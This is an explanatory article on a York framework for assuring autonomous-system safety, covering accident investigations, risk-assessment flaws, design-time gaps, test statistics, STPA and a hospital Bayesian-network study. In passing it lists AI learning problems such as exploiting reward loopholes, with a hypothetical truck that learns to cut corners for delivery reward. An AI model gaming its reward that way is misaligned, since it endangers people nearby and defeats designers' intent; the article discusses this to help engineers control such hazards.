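# McDermid, Jia and Habli's framework for the safety assurance of autonomous systems

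## Why the authors thought existing safety analysis would fail

Safety engineers try to show that a machine will not hurt people, or will do so only acceptably rarely. They do most of this work before the machine is switched on, by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious it is, and changing the design. An autonomous system is harder to analyse this way. It makes decisions people would otherwise have made, with or without a human monitoring it, and its behaviour often depends on software that has learned from examples and on surroundings that nobody can list in full. In *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2019), John McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York proposed that engineers still start from design-time analysis, then apply machine learning to data from operation to find out where that analysis was wrong.

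McDermid, Jia and Habli presented the paper at AISafety 2019, a workshop of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They were supported by the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a University of York research programme that ran from 2018 to 2023. Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity, and the university together put £12 million into the programme, according to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The authors called their framework a "direction of travel" and had not applied it to an autonomous system, so the case for it relies heavily on what went wrong in some real accidents and on known weaknesses in risk analysis.

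A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm to people. For example, a driverless warehouse truck rolling towards a worker its scanner cannot see is a hazard, whether or not it hits the worker. A *safety case* is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a stated context. The truck's safety case could argue that it stops within two metres, as brake tests on the warehouse floor confirm, and that staff keep out of the marked aisles. If the floor gets wet or staff start taking short cuts, the argument may no longer hold, even though the truck is the same. *Assurance* is justified confidence in a system's capabilities, including its safety.

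### Three accident histories

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit the side of a trailer crossing the road, killing the car's driver. The car was running on Autopilot, which combined lane-keeping with a cruise control that kept its distance from the vehicle ahead. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. Neither Autopilot nor the separate emergency brake responded, although nothing had broken.

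Tesla relied on the driver to see the truck. The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and to use lane-keeping only on highways with controlled entry and exit. During 37 minutes of Autopilot use on that trip, the system sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total. It displayed seven warnings but never switched itself off. It also let the driver use Autopilot on roads that the manual ruled out, including the one where the crash happened. The NTSB listed the truck driver's failure to yield first among the causes, but it also blamed a design that permitted such long inattention, and it noted that sensing a hand on the wheel is a poor way to tell where a driver is looking. A safety analysis that assumed drivers follow the manual would have missed both the inattention and the use on excluded roads.

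The second accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. McDermid, Jia and Habli had only the NTSB's preliminary report, but it showed that the software had detected her about six seconds before impact and that Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control. It also showed that Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene but had not designed the system to alert that person.

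The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out three months after the workshop and explains much more. The software variously classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms. By then a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe.

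That left the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per vehicle to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Either decision might have been defensible alone, but together they removed the safeguards that could have compensated for one person's lapse. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective countermeasures.

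Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, has a longer history of losses. Its operators choose waypoints from a ground station and the aircraft flies itself between them, as The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) explains. In October 2014, one Watchkeeper's control system wrongly detected a landing during the final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. In February 2017, a blocked airspeed probe caused another to climb and dive erratically until it stalled. UAS Vision's *2017 Watchkeeper Crash Report Published* reports that investigators criticised Thales, the manufacturer, for not fully understanding how its algorithms responded to losing accurate sensor data.

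The next aircraft crashed into Cardigan Bay that March, during a training flight. Janes, the defence publisher, reported a suspected computer failure that had disabled a back-up component, while Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* adds inadequate training as a contributing cause. McDermid, Jia and Habli took up the themes of the official inquiry into this loss, the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). Janes reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the authority's former head, faulted Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the aircraft works, making too little use of simulation and recorded data, and giving crews a needlessly complex system.

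The York authors turned these findings into a causal model in which the design model (the engineers' picture of how the aircraft behaves), the crew's understanding of the aircraft and the crew's workload become mismatched. One mismatch can lead to another. Engineers write manuals and training from the design model, so anything missing from that model is also missing from the crew's understanding. When the aircraft does something unexpected, the crew must work out why while still operating it, and a complicated interface leaves them little attention to spare. A list of components and their failure rates would include the blocked probe, but not a crew trying to make sense of flight-control logic that the manufacturer itself did not fully understand.

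### Flaws that better numbers cannot repair

The authors also had a more general reason for doubt. Quantitative risk assessment estimates how often each hazard is likely to arise and how much harm would follow. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) reviewed the evidence on whether such estimates are accurate and found that it suggested they are not. (McDermid is an author of both papers.) In benchmark exercises, separate teams had assessed the same industrial plants from the same source data. Their estimates for the same accident commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes by as much as a million.

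Experience seldom reveals errors in such estimates. If an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident at the plant are almost no evidence that it was right. The most extreme figure Rae and colleagues had seen was a probability of 1 in 10<sup>72</sup> that a mechanical containment system would fail on demand. It came from assuming that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently.

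They sorted the flaws they had found in risk assessments into five levels. An assessment reaches a level only when it has none of the flaws in the lower levels.

| Level | State of the assessment | A flaw typical of this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | The record is too incomplete to show how the analysts worked | No description of the system's boundary |
| 2. Invalid | Errors in the analysis far outweigh the uncertainty it set out to measure | Human or software contributions to accidents left out |
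| 3. Valid but inaccurate | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | No means of keeping the assessment current |
| 4. Accurate but challengeable | Competent people can still disagree, because data or science run out | Disputed extrapolation from data |
| Ω. Ideal | No systematic uncertainty remains; nobody can reach this level | None |

The order matters because a flaw low on the scale hides or outweighs those above it. If a report does not describe the system's boundary, a reviewer cannot tell whether the analysts forgot the human operator or deliberately excluded her. If they forgot her, the result will still be wrong even with a better failure rate for the radar. Rae and colleagues also expected that correcting level-two flaws would usually reveal further serious ones.

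The accident histories seem to belong at level two. The flaws listed there include unfounded assumptions about how well a safeguard works, as in Uber's reliance on a lone operator. They also include analysing a misunderstood description of the system, as with Watchkeeper, and wrongly assuming that the designed behaviour is safe, as on the road at Williston. More careful arithmetic would not have helped in any of these cases.

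Rae and colleagues called their scale a hypothesis. They checked it against nine published peer reviews of risk assessments, on subjects from a nuclear reactor study to gluten in food, and found all but two of the listed flaws at least once. None of the nine concerned an autonomous system. They still wanted engineers to assess risk, since they believed that doing it well probably leads to safer designs. McDermid, Jia, Habli, Calinescu and other York researchers later took a similarly moderate position on autonomy. *The Safety of Autonomy* argues that existing safety processes remain valid but fall short when used alone, and so need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

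### What autonomy adds

The York programme had drawn up a list of fourteen "critical barriers to assurance", which appears in Kelly's *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The 2019 paper concentrates on two areas from that list.

In monitoring and handover, a person watches the automation and must take control when it reaches its limits. But people are bad at watching reliable machines. The NTSB, reviewing research in its Tempe report, noted that the better an automated system works, the more likely its operator is to grow complacent and miss a failure. Suppose the automation fails dangerously on one trip in 1,000, and an alert operator misses one failure in 100. A safety case might naturally multiply the two to get one uncaught failure in 100,000 trips. That calculation treats the probabilities as independent, when the operator's attention depends on how reliable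 the automation has been. If long stretches of good performance have made operators so inattentive that they miss half of the failures, the true figure is one in 2,000, which is fifty times worse.

The other area is training and testing. Engineers can check conventional software against a written requirement. For a learned component, much of the requirement is implicit in the training examples, and tests cover only the situations someone thought to include. It is hard to write down everything that makes a shape in the road a pedestrian, so it is also hard to show that the examples cover it. Kelly's related questions for the programme included how engineers can see enough of what a system has learned, and whether they can complete the safety reasoning before operation at all. He also asked how to assure normal functions, since safety work has traditionally concentrated on failures. This matters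 in cases like Williston, where the car did what Tesla had designed it to do.

AI researchers had been working on similar problems, but they meant something different by "safety". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways a learning system's behaviour can depart from what its designers wanted. The system may cause harmful side effects, exploit loopholes in its reward, misbehave where human feedback is scarce, take dangerous actions while exploring, or break down when conditions differ from those in training. These researchers treat safety largely as a matter of how the learning system behaves, whereas engineers ask whether the whole system, used in a particular place, will harm people.

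McDermid, Jia and Habli treated the "concrete problems" as possible causes of hazards. For example, the warehouse truck's software might earn reward for deliveries per hour and learn to cut across a corner. This would be a nuisance in an empty building, but it creates a hazard where people walk round the corner, so the analyst should trace and control it like any other cause. This approach gives engineers a set of causes that older checklists lack. It also implies that solving all five problems would not be enough to make a system safe, because a learning component that works correctly can still be part of a vehicle whose braking, staffing or operating rules are wrong.

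### The four elements of the framework

The framework's basic idea comes from Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher who distinguished "work as imagined", the job as managers and procedure writers picture it, from "work as done", the job as people actually carry it out. McDermid, Jia and Habli widened the contrast from work to the whole setting of an autonomous system, and arrived at four elements:

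- The **real world** is the system together with its actual surroundings and the people in them.
- The **world as imagined** consists of the design models, the simulations and the safety analyses that engineers make from them.
- The **world as observed** is the data recorded in operation, along with whatever machine learning finds in those data.
- The **safety case** is the argument that the system is safe to operate, and it draws on both the imagined and the observed world.

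Designers build what they know of the real world into their models. Analysis of those models supplies the first evidence for the safety case, which supports the decision to put the system into service. Machine learning then searches the data from operation for patterns that confirm or contradict the safety argument, and engineers use the results to revise the safety case and correct the models. The authors call a mismatch between the real world and either of the other two worlds a gap. The observed world can have gaps too, because sensors record only what someone chose to record.

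The second half of this loop was missing in the Tempe crash. In the world as imagined, pedestrians did not set out to cross between crosswalks. But Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they had occasionally met people doing this. The company even trained operators to expect it, yet the software that predicted pedestrians' paths still could not assign them the goal of crossing there.

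## Building the safety case before the system operates

Before an autonomous system goes into service, engineers must rely mostly on the world as imagined. In McDermid, Jia and Habli's framework, they first model the system and its surroundings and identify the hazards. They then trace each hazard to any machine-learning component that could cause it, examine the gaps that could make the analysis wrong, and argue that the remaining gaps are small enough for limited operation.

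### From hazard to component and back

One hazard for a driverless shuttle bus crossing a series of junctions is that it moves towards a pedestrian without slowing down. The brakes might have failed, or the software could be at fault. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid and colleagues distinguish errors in a system's picture of the world from decisions that would be wrong even if the picture were perfect. The bus might fail to detect the pedestrian, which is an error in the picture, or detect her and pull out anyway, which is a bad decision. Separating the two lets an analyst put the safety requirement on the right component.

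*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces the chain of causes into the learned component. Poor training data or an unsuitable design leaves the model with a weakness that makes it give wrong outputs for certain inputs. If no later check catches a wrong output, the vehicle may do something unsafe. For example, the shuttle's developers might have had few pictures of people standing against a low sun, so its detector works poorly in glare. At sunset, it might miss a person at a junction, and the shuttle would keep going. Engineers can break this chain in several places, for example by collecting more pictures, checking the camera against radar or making the shuttle approach junctions slowly.

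They also need a requirement that they can test. "Detect pedestrians" is too vague. Burton would have them state what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. He writes the general condition as

∀*i* ∈ *I*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *I* is the set of possible inputs and *M*(*i*) is the component's output for input *i*. Whenever the assumptions *A* hold (for example, that the lens is clean), the output must satisfy the guarantee *G*. Nobody can check every input, so engineers must infer from tests and other evidence that the condition holds often enough.

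Test results support a claim about the detector. That claim, together with evidence about the radar check, the brakes and the speed limit, supports a larger claim about the whole system, that the shuttle will not run into people at junctions. The larger claim also depends on the assumptions, so someone has to show that the lens will stay clean.

All this starts from the list of hazards, and engineers won't trace a hazard that isn't on it. Rae and colleagues point out that no test can show such a list to be complete. They cite a study by Suokas and Pyy, who compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the plants' accident and incident records over the following years. A significant number of hazards were discovered only in operation. The analysts were best at foreseeing physical failures and worst at foreseeing management and design problems, which is discouraging for anyone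 analysing an autonomous system.

### The ten gaps

Five of the ten gaps lie between the real world and the world as imagined. Engineers may make false assumptions, leave something important out of the problem, build a model that lacks fidelity, train a component on unsuitable data, or understate their uncertainty.

Cases from the wider safety literature illustrate all ten. The cases for assumptions and sensing come from Leveson's account of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). The training-data case comes from Burton, the uncertainty case from Rae and colleagues, and the rest from the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The third column of each table gives the closest match in Rae and colleagues' catalogue of risk assessment flaws.

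| Gap in the imagined world | Example | Closest flaw | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Everyone at Moerdijk believed the catalyst could not react with a chemical used to warm the reactor. Its composition had changed since the tests. | Mismatch between the assessment and reality | A list of assumptions, with the source of each and the date of its last check |
| Framing | A rental firm's anti-theft device disabled any parked car that moved. Nobody had considered ferries, and the cars could not drive off. | Major omissions | The boundary of the analysis, a reason for each exclusion, and comments from operators and maintainers |
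| Model fidelity | A flight simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops. Pilots braked too hard and kept breaking the pedals. | Use of a model outside its valid scope | Comparisons of the model with measurements, including the conditions that nobody compared |
| Training data | A pedestrian detector learns a chance association in its training images and reports people who are not there. | Too little rigour in selecting source data | Counts of examples for each hazardous situation, their origin, and checks on their labels |
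| Uncertainty | Designers built Fukushima to withstand a 5.7-metre tsunami. Modelling suggested that 15.7 metres was credible, and a 14-metre wave struck. | Poor characterisation of uncertainty | Ranges for the main estimates, results from rival models, and the effect of each on the conclusion |

The other five gaps lie between the real world and the world as observed. Sensors may not register something, or algorithms may misread it. A fault may hide it, people may misunderstand it, or the system may lack the time or computing power to deal with it.

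| Gap in the observed world | Example | Closest flaw | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The Moerdijk reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots that formed. | False assumptions about how easily problems can be detected | Sensor tests in the worst permitted conditions, and a list of relevant things that no sensor measures |
| Algorithmic limitations | The Mars Polar Lander's software took signals from its unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up. | Designed behaviour assumed to be safe | Error rates for each type of error and condition, including the longest runs of errors |
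| Failure conditions | Before a mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, maintenance work had disabled an air traffic controller's audible alert without his knowledge. | Only some operations considered | Tests that disable sensors, alarms and links, and show whether the operators and the logs register the loss |
| Human or team performance | Pilots landing in Moscow in 2012 expected the thrust reversers to deploy and applied high engine power. The reversers did not deploy, and the aircraft sped up. | Human contribution left out | Trials with ordinary operators at realistic workloads, including what they believed was happening |
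| Resource limitations | In a hypothetical case, a brake controller's processing delay makes an aircraft brake too late after touchdown. | No close match | Worst-case timings on the actual hardware under its heaviest load |

The two groups are connected because gaps can carry over from one world into the other. McDermid, Jia and Habli call these *inherited gaps*. If the shuttle's designers don't consider people crossing between parked cars, they will probably leave such people out of the training data. The detector may then miss them on the road, and an engineer searching its log of detected pedestrians would find no sign of the problem. To expose an inherited gap, an assessor needs a record that does not depend on the same design model, such as footage that people have checked by hand.

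McDermid, Jia and Habli admit that their list is not exhaustive. For example, putting stickers on a road sign to confuse a detector does not fit neatly under any of the ten headings. The list works better as a set of prompts than as a checklist to complete.

### Training and test data

McDermid, Jia and Habli ask the developers of a learned component to use training and test data that cover the operating conditions, with extra weight on hazardous situations. They also ask developers to justify their mix of real and simulated data and the settings that shape learning, such as the size of the model or the penalty for each kind of mistake.

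The penalties affect safety directly. A developer who penalises a missed pedestrian and a false alarm equally has made a judgement about risk, perhaps without noticing. Burton notes that later checks can often filter out false alarms but may have no effective way to recover a pedestrian the detector missed. It may therefore make sense to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. The developer then has to show that the later checks remove false alarms without also removing real pedestrians.

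Hazardous situations need extra weight in the test data because a random sample may include few of them. Suppose that junctions in low sun make up 0.5% of the shuttle's driving and that every test image contains a pedestrian. A developer who draws 10,000 images at random from the driving record will get about 50 taken at such junctions. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in all 50. If its true miss rate at these junctions is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 with *n* = 50 gives *p* ≈ 0.058, so the test supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate there is below about 6%.

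To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 low-sun images without a miss. A random sample would need about 60,000 images to include that many, so filming junctions at sunset takes much less effort. One miss among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and the developer would need about 470 images in all, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

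If a detector missed 6% of pedestrians at junctions when the sun is low and nobody anywhere else, its overall accuracy would still be 99.97%, so the problem would not be apparent from the overall score.

These calculations assume that the images are independent of one another and representative of what the shuttle will meet. Three hundred consecutive frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second cover ten seconds and may all show the same woman at the same junction, so they are closer to one test than to 300. Independence also matters when engineers work out how a miss affects the vehicle. With a 1% miss rate and independent errors, the detector would miss the same person three times in a row only once in a million. But a problem such as glare lasts, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next two. Burton therefore wants engineers to examine how errors cluster as well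 as how often they occur.

Simulation can supply any number of low-sun images, but it can break both assumptions. If the software draws glare the same way every time, 300 scenes may be the same test repeated with only the coats and pavements changed. If it leaves out reflections inside the lens, the images do not represent the real camera, and adding more will not help. To justify using simulated images, the developer could film some real junctions, recreate them in the simulator and check that the detector fails at the same junctions in both.

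Burton says that test inputs should reflect the distribution expected in operation, but a test set weighted toward low sun does not, which makes the overall risk harder to estimate. The developer can deal with this by measuring the miss rate separately for each condition and weighting each rate by how often the condition occurs. A 1% miss rate in low sun adds 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate if low-sun junctions are 0.5% of driving, and 0.02 points if they are 2%. Burton accepts that nobody can fully know the operating distribution for something as complex as automated driving, so any calculated failure rate is an approximation.

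Testing also becomes impractical when the target failure rate is very low. By the same arithmetic, a developer would need about three million independent images without a miss to support a claim that the miss rate is below one in a million. Burton concludes that failure-rate tests will usually not be enough alone. Engineers also need evidence about why the model makes errors and how many of those errors the later checks catch.

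### Deciding what is small enough

Some risk remains after all this work, and McDermid, Jia and Habli set no threshold for how much is acceptable. Burton's version of the decision requires the probability that the component meets its guarantee, given that the assumptions hold, to be at least some value *AC*, the acceptance criterion. But someone still has to choose *AC*, and several of the ten gaps have no obvious unit of measurement, so it is hard to say, for example, how much bad framing equals a 1% miss rate. Five years after the framework, McDermid and colleagues acknowledged that York's approach was still "not precise about the level of evidence needed".

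This is a serious omission because a team with no threshold can look at its results first and then decide that they are good enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes a criticism of safety cases in general by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson cites the official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. An assessor could guard against this bias by making the team fix its limits before testing and asking what result would have stopped the project.

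Limiting operation makes the decision easier. If the shuttle's developers cannot collect enough low-sun images, they can keep it off the road around sunrise and sunset. This restriction narrows its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is meant to operate, such as road types, weather and speeds. It also assumes that the shuttle will be off the road before the sun gets low, but a shuttle running late may still be at a junction.

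### The alternative of STPA

Leveson is also the leading advocate of a rival way to find hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or software, acts on a model of the thing it controls. If that model is wrong, an accident can happen even if no part has broken.

Analysts using STPA start by naming the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to take it at all, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each dangerous action or omission. In one example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft's wheel-speed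 signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The automatic brake controller registers the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

McDermid, Jia and Habli doubted that STPA would close the gaps they described. One reason to share that doubt is that analysts draw the control diagram from what they already know, so it belongs to the world as imagined. STPA would lead them to ask what happens if the shuttle's detector misses a pedestrian, but it would not reveal that the detector misses one in twenty at sunset.

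Later evidence partly supports the doubt. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All but two modelled only the system in operation and left out data collection and training, where a learned component's faults may originate. However, the fault may be in how people have used STPA, since an analyst can include in the control diagram the people who label the training images. Qi and colleagues proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, that covers the stages of development and the layers inside a learned model, and demonstrated it on an automatic emergency braking system.

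STPA's defenders argue that older methods miss too much. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that engineers cannot understand failures in a complex system by studying its components separately, because some properties arise only when the components interact. Leveson and Thomas claimed that in every comparison until then, STPA had found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more. Leveson has since written, more cautiously, that there have been very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones have weaknesses.

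The comparison she considers best concerned the equipment for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team had analysed the equipment using HAZOP, an established method in which analysts consider possible deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, with less than half the people and less than half the time, then applied STPA. It knew nothing of the fire and had only information from before the plant opened, yet it identified the causes. The result is impressive, but it comes from one plant, and this equipment raises few of the perception problems of a driverless vehicle. The comparison also doesn't show whether STPA would reveal more than a careful search through the ten gaps.

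The two approaches overlap a good deal. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to look for scenarios such as inadequate sensors, flawed algorithms, processing delays and mistaken human beliefs, which correspond closely to the gaps in the observed world. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended the method to systems that change their own behaviour while running, and found it applicable to three examples from the literature. The main drawback of STPA is the effort it takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which builds on STPA, describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. A team with the resources could use STPA to find dangerous scenarios and the York list to challenge the diagram and the data behind them.

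Leveson and Thomas also agree with the York authors that a design-time analysis can go out of date. They advise engineers to record each assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it is false. At Überlingen, the designers of the collision-avoidance arrangements had assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty and that airlines would train pilots to obey the on-board collision warning if it conflicted with a controller's instruction. The control centre had been breaking the first assumption at night for some time, and the airline involved had long been breaking the second. Checking either assumption could have given warning before the aircraft collided.

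## Correcting the safety case with data from operation

Once the shuttle is carrying passengers, engineers can begin the second half of the loop, which McDermid, Jia and Habli considered the most novel part of their framework. The engineers use machine learning to find which factors tend to occur together in the operating data, and compare the results with the hazards and causes in the safety analysis. If the results differ from the analysis, the engineers find out why and change the design, the conditions in which the system may operate, or the safety argument.

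For example, the analysis might list low sun as a cause of late braking but not wet roads. If the shuttle's logs also link late braking to wet roads at midday, engineers might discover that reflections confuse the detector. They could retrain the detector or keep the shuttle off the road in rain. If the delay turns out to be harmless, they could explain why in the safety case.

### Learning a Bayesian network

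The York researchers looked for such links with a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows join variables that depend on one another. A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. For example, whether a patient misses a dose of a drug may depend on whether her blood pressure is low, which may depend on whether she has had an epidural, which delivers painkillers near the spine.

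*Structure learning* finds the arrows. A program tries changes to the graph, such as adding or removing an arrow, and keeps those that improve a score for how well the graph accounts for the data. This can separate direct links from indirect ones. If epidurals lead to missed doses only by lowering blood pressure, then among patients with the same blood pressure, those with an epidural should miss no more doses than the others. The program should then draw arrows from epidurals to blood pressure and from blood pressure to missed doses, but none directly from epidurals to missed doses. The arrows show statistical dependence, which may not reflect cause and effect.

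*Parameter learning* fills in the tables. Simply counting cases is unreliable when there are few of them, so the usual method adds some imaginary observations, spread evenly. Their total number is the *equivalent sample size* (ESS). If a variable has *r* possible values and its parents have *q* combinations of values, each cell of its table gets ESS/(*r* × *q*) imaginary observations. The estimated probability is then

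(*n* + ESS/(*r* × *q*)) / (*N* + ESS/*q*)

Here *N* is the number of real records with a given combination of parents' values, and *n* is how many of those have the value in question.

Suppose 3 of 10 patients with low blood pressure missed a dose. Blood pressure (low or normal) and the dose (missed or given) each have two values, so *r* and *q* are both 2. An ESS of 4 puts one imaginary patient in each of the four cells and gives (3 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.33. An ESS of 40 puts ten in each cell and gives (3 + 10)/(10 + 20) = 0.43, well above the 0.30 in the records.

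The ESS also affects which arrows the program finds. Suppose there are ten patients with an epidural and ten without, and five missed doses in each group, so the data show no link. The widely used BDeu score favours leaving out the arrow by 2.8 to 1 at an ESS of 4, but by only 1.2 to 1 at an ESS of 40. *Robust learning Bayesian networks for prior belief* (2012) describes how a large ESS tends to add arrows until every variable is linked to every other. Analysts typically choose a small value such as 1 so that the data outweigh the prior, according to *Beyond Uniform Priors in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2017). In safety work, engineers could investigate a cause that does not exist because of a false arrow, or overlook a real one because an arrow is missing.

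### The beta-blocker study

The 2019 paper includes a short healthcare example. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) give a much fuller account in *A Framework for Assurance of Medication Safety using Machine Learning* and add a second method of analysis. They study the use of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, around chest surgery. Such surgery can bring on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a fatal stroke, so patients who were taking beta-blockers before the operation should continue afterwards. This is difficult after removal of the oesophagus, because the patient cannot take anything by mouth for about a week and bisoprolol, a common beta-blocker, has no intravenous form. Staff may be less familiar with the beta-blockers that have one, and they can make mistakes when converting the dose.

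The team drew a flowchart of the decisions that doctors, pharmacists and nurses make, then analysed it with SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software and information flows. Analysts using SHARD ask what would happen if each step were left out, done unnecessarily, done too early or late, or done incorrectly. They identified five hazards: a patient might receive no beta-blocker, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, too little or too much.

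It tested only the analysis of the first hazard, a patient receiving no beta-blocker, for which it had listed five possible causes:

- Nurses withhold the drug because the patient's blood pressure is low, perhaps after an epidural.
- Someone prescribes or dispenses a form that the patient cannot take.
- Nobody prescribes or dispenses the drug at all.
- A short-staffed ward misses doses.
- The infusion equipment fails.

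The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of US intensive care records. The team found 7,202 relevant hospital encounters but did not report the number of patients, which may be smaller because one person can have several encounters. For each encounter, it extracted six variables: whether the patient had chest surgery, received beta-blockers before surgery, received them within 24 hours afterwards, had low blood pressure the next morning, had an epidural, and had atrial fibrillation. The database did not cover staffing or equipment, so the team could test only low blood pressure and epidurals, and not understaffing, which it had suggested might be the most likely cause.

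The learned network mostly agreed with the safety analysis, but it linked beta-blockers after surgery directly to both low blood pressure and epidurals, and it did not link epidurals to low blood pressure. According to the SHARD analysis, epidurals should have mattered only because they lower blood pressure. The team first suspected that drugs given to raise blood pressure had hidden some of the low readings, but correcting for those drugs did not change the network. The team then considered that a single morning reading might miss a drop soon after the epidural, or that nurses might be withholding beta-blockers from anyone with an epidural as a precaution.

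The team investigated with *process mining*, which reconstructs the order of events from time-stamped records. In 88 of 141 epidural cases, low blood pressure was the next event after the epidural, so the morning reading had probably missed some of these drops. None of these patients had both chest surgery and earlier beta-blockers, so the minimum treatment guideline did not require beta-blockers afterwards. This explained why so few had received them. The team concluded that nurses were not following the suspected practice. It kept low blood pressure in the safety argument as a cause of missed doses but left out epidurals.

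The evidence did not justify leaving out epidurals. A missed beta-blocker is a hazard for patients who have had chest surgery and were already taking the drug, and none of the 141 cases involved such a patient. Jia and colleagues themselves wanted more data on these patients. In her doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, Jia (2021) presents the study without the process mining. She leaves open the explanation involving nurses and suggests asking clinicians or observing them at work.

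The team also used the network to estimate probabilities for patients who had chest surgery and had previously taken beta-blockers. The chance of atrial fibrillation was 60% for patients who did not receive a beta-blocker after surgery and 49% for those who did. The chance of receiving one was 45% with normal blood pressure and 24% with low blood pressure. More than half of the patients with normal blood pressure did not receive one, so missed doses must have had important causes other than low blood pressure.

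Jia and colleagues said the 11-point difference in atrial fibrillation confirmed that continuing beta-blockers is beneficial. However, doctors may withhold the drugs from sicker patients, who may be more likely to develop atrial fibrillation anyway. The team acknowledged that it might have included patients with chronic atrial fibrillation. It identified the condition from diagnosis codes beginning with 427, which also cover other heart rhythm disorders.

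The network was poor at predicting who would develop atrial fibrillation. On the 20% of records kept for testing, it was right 72% of the time but identified only 6% of the cases. These figures imply that about 28% of the test records showed the condition, so predicting that nobody had it would have been right just as often. The team also found that the learned structure was quite sensitive to the ESS and knew of no accepted rule for choosing it. The paper does not give the value used.

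### Applying the method to autonomous systems

The study examined a hospital process with no autonomous system in it. It shows that engineers can turn part of a hazard analysis into variables, test it against records and find a disagreement worth investigating. The team could not test whether doing so makes anyone safer, because they could not change practice in the American hospitals that supplied the data. Jia also warns that the results may not apply to other hospitals and that the approach would probably work only with tabular data.

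A shuttle's cameras record images, so someone would first have to turn them into a table with columns such as "pedestrian present" and "sun low". If the shuttle's own detector fills in the pedestrian column, the table will leave out any pedestrians the detector missed.

Serious accidents may also be too rare to learn from. The York researchers propose studying everyday operation, including what goes right, so that engineers need not wait for an accident. Missed doses were common enough to study, and engineers could study the shuttle's late braking in the same way. This helps only if the events they record are the ones that lead to serious accidents.

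Jia and colleagues accept that the results can be no better than the records. They consider it useful to discover a weakness in the data, because the hospital then knows what to record next. That is reasonable as a long-term plan, but the current safety case still has to rely on the data available now.

They also warn against mistaking correlation for cause, and recommend checking results with clinicians and a second method. Process mining provided an ordinary explanation for the link between epidurals and missing beta-blockers. Yet the same paper mistakes correlation for cause when it treats the 11-point difference as a benefit of treatment.

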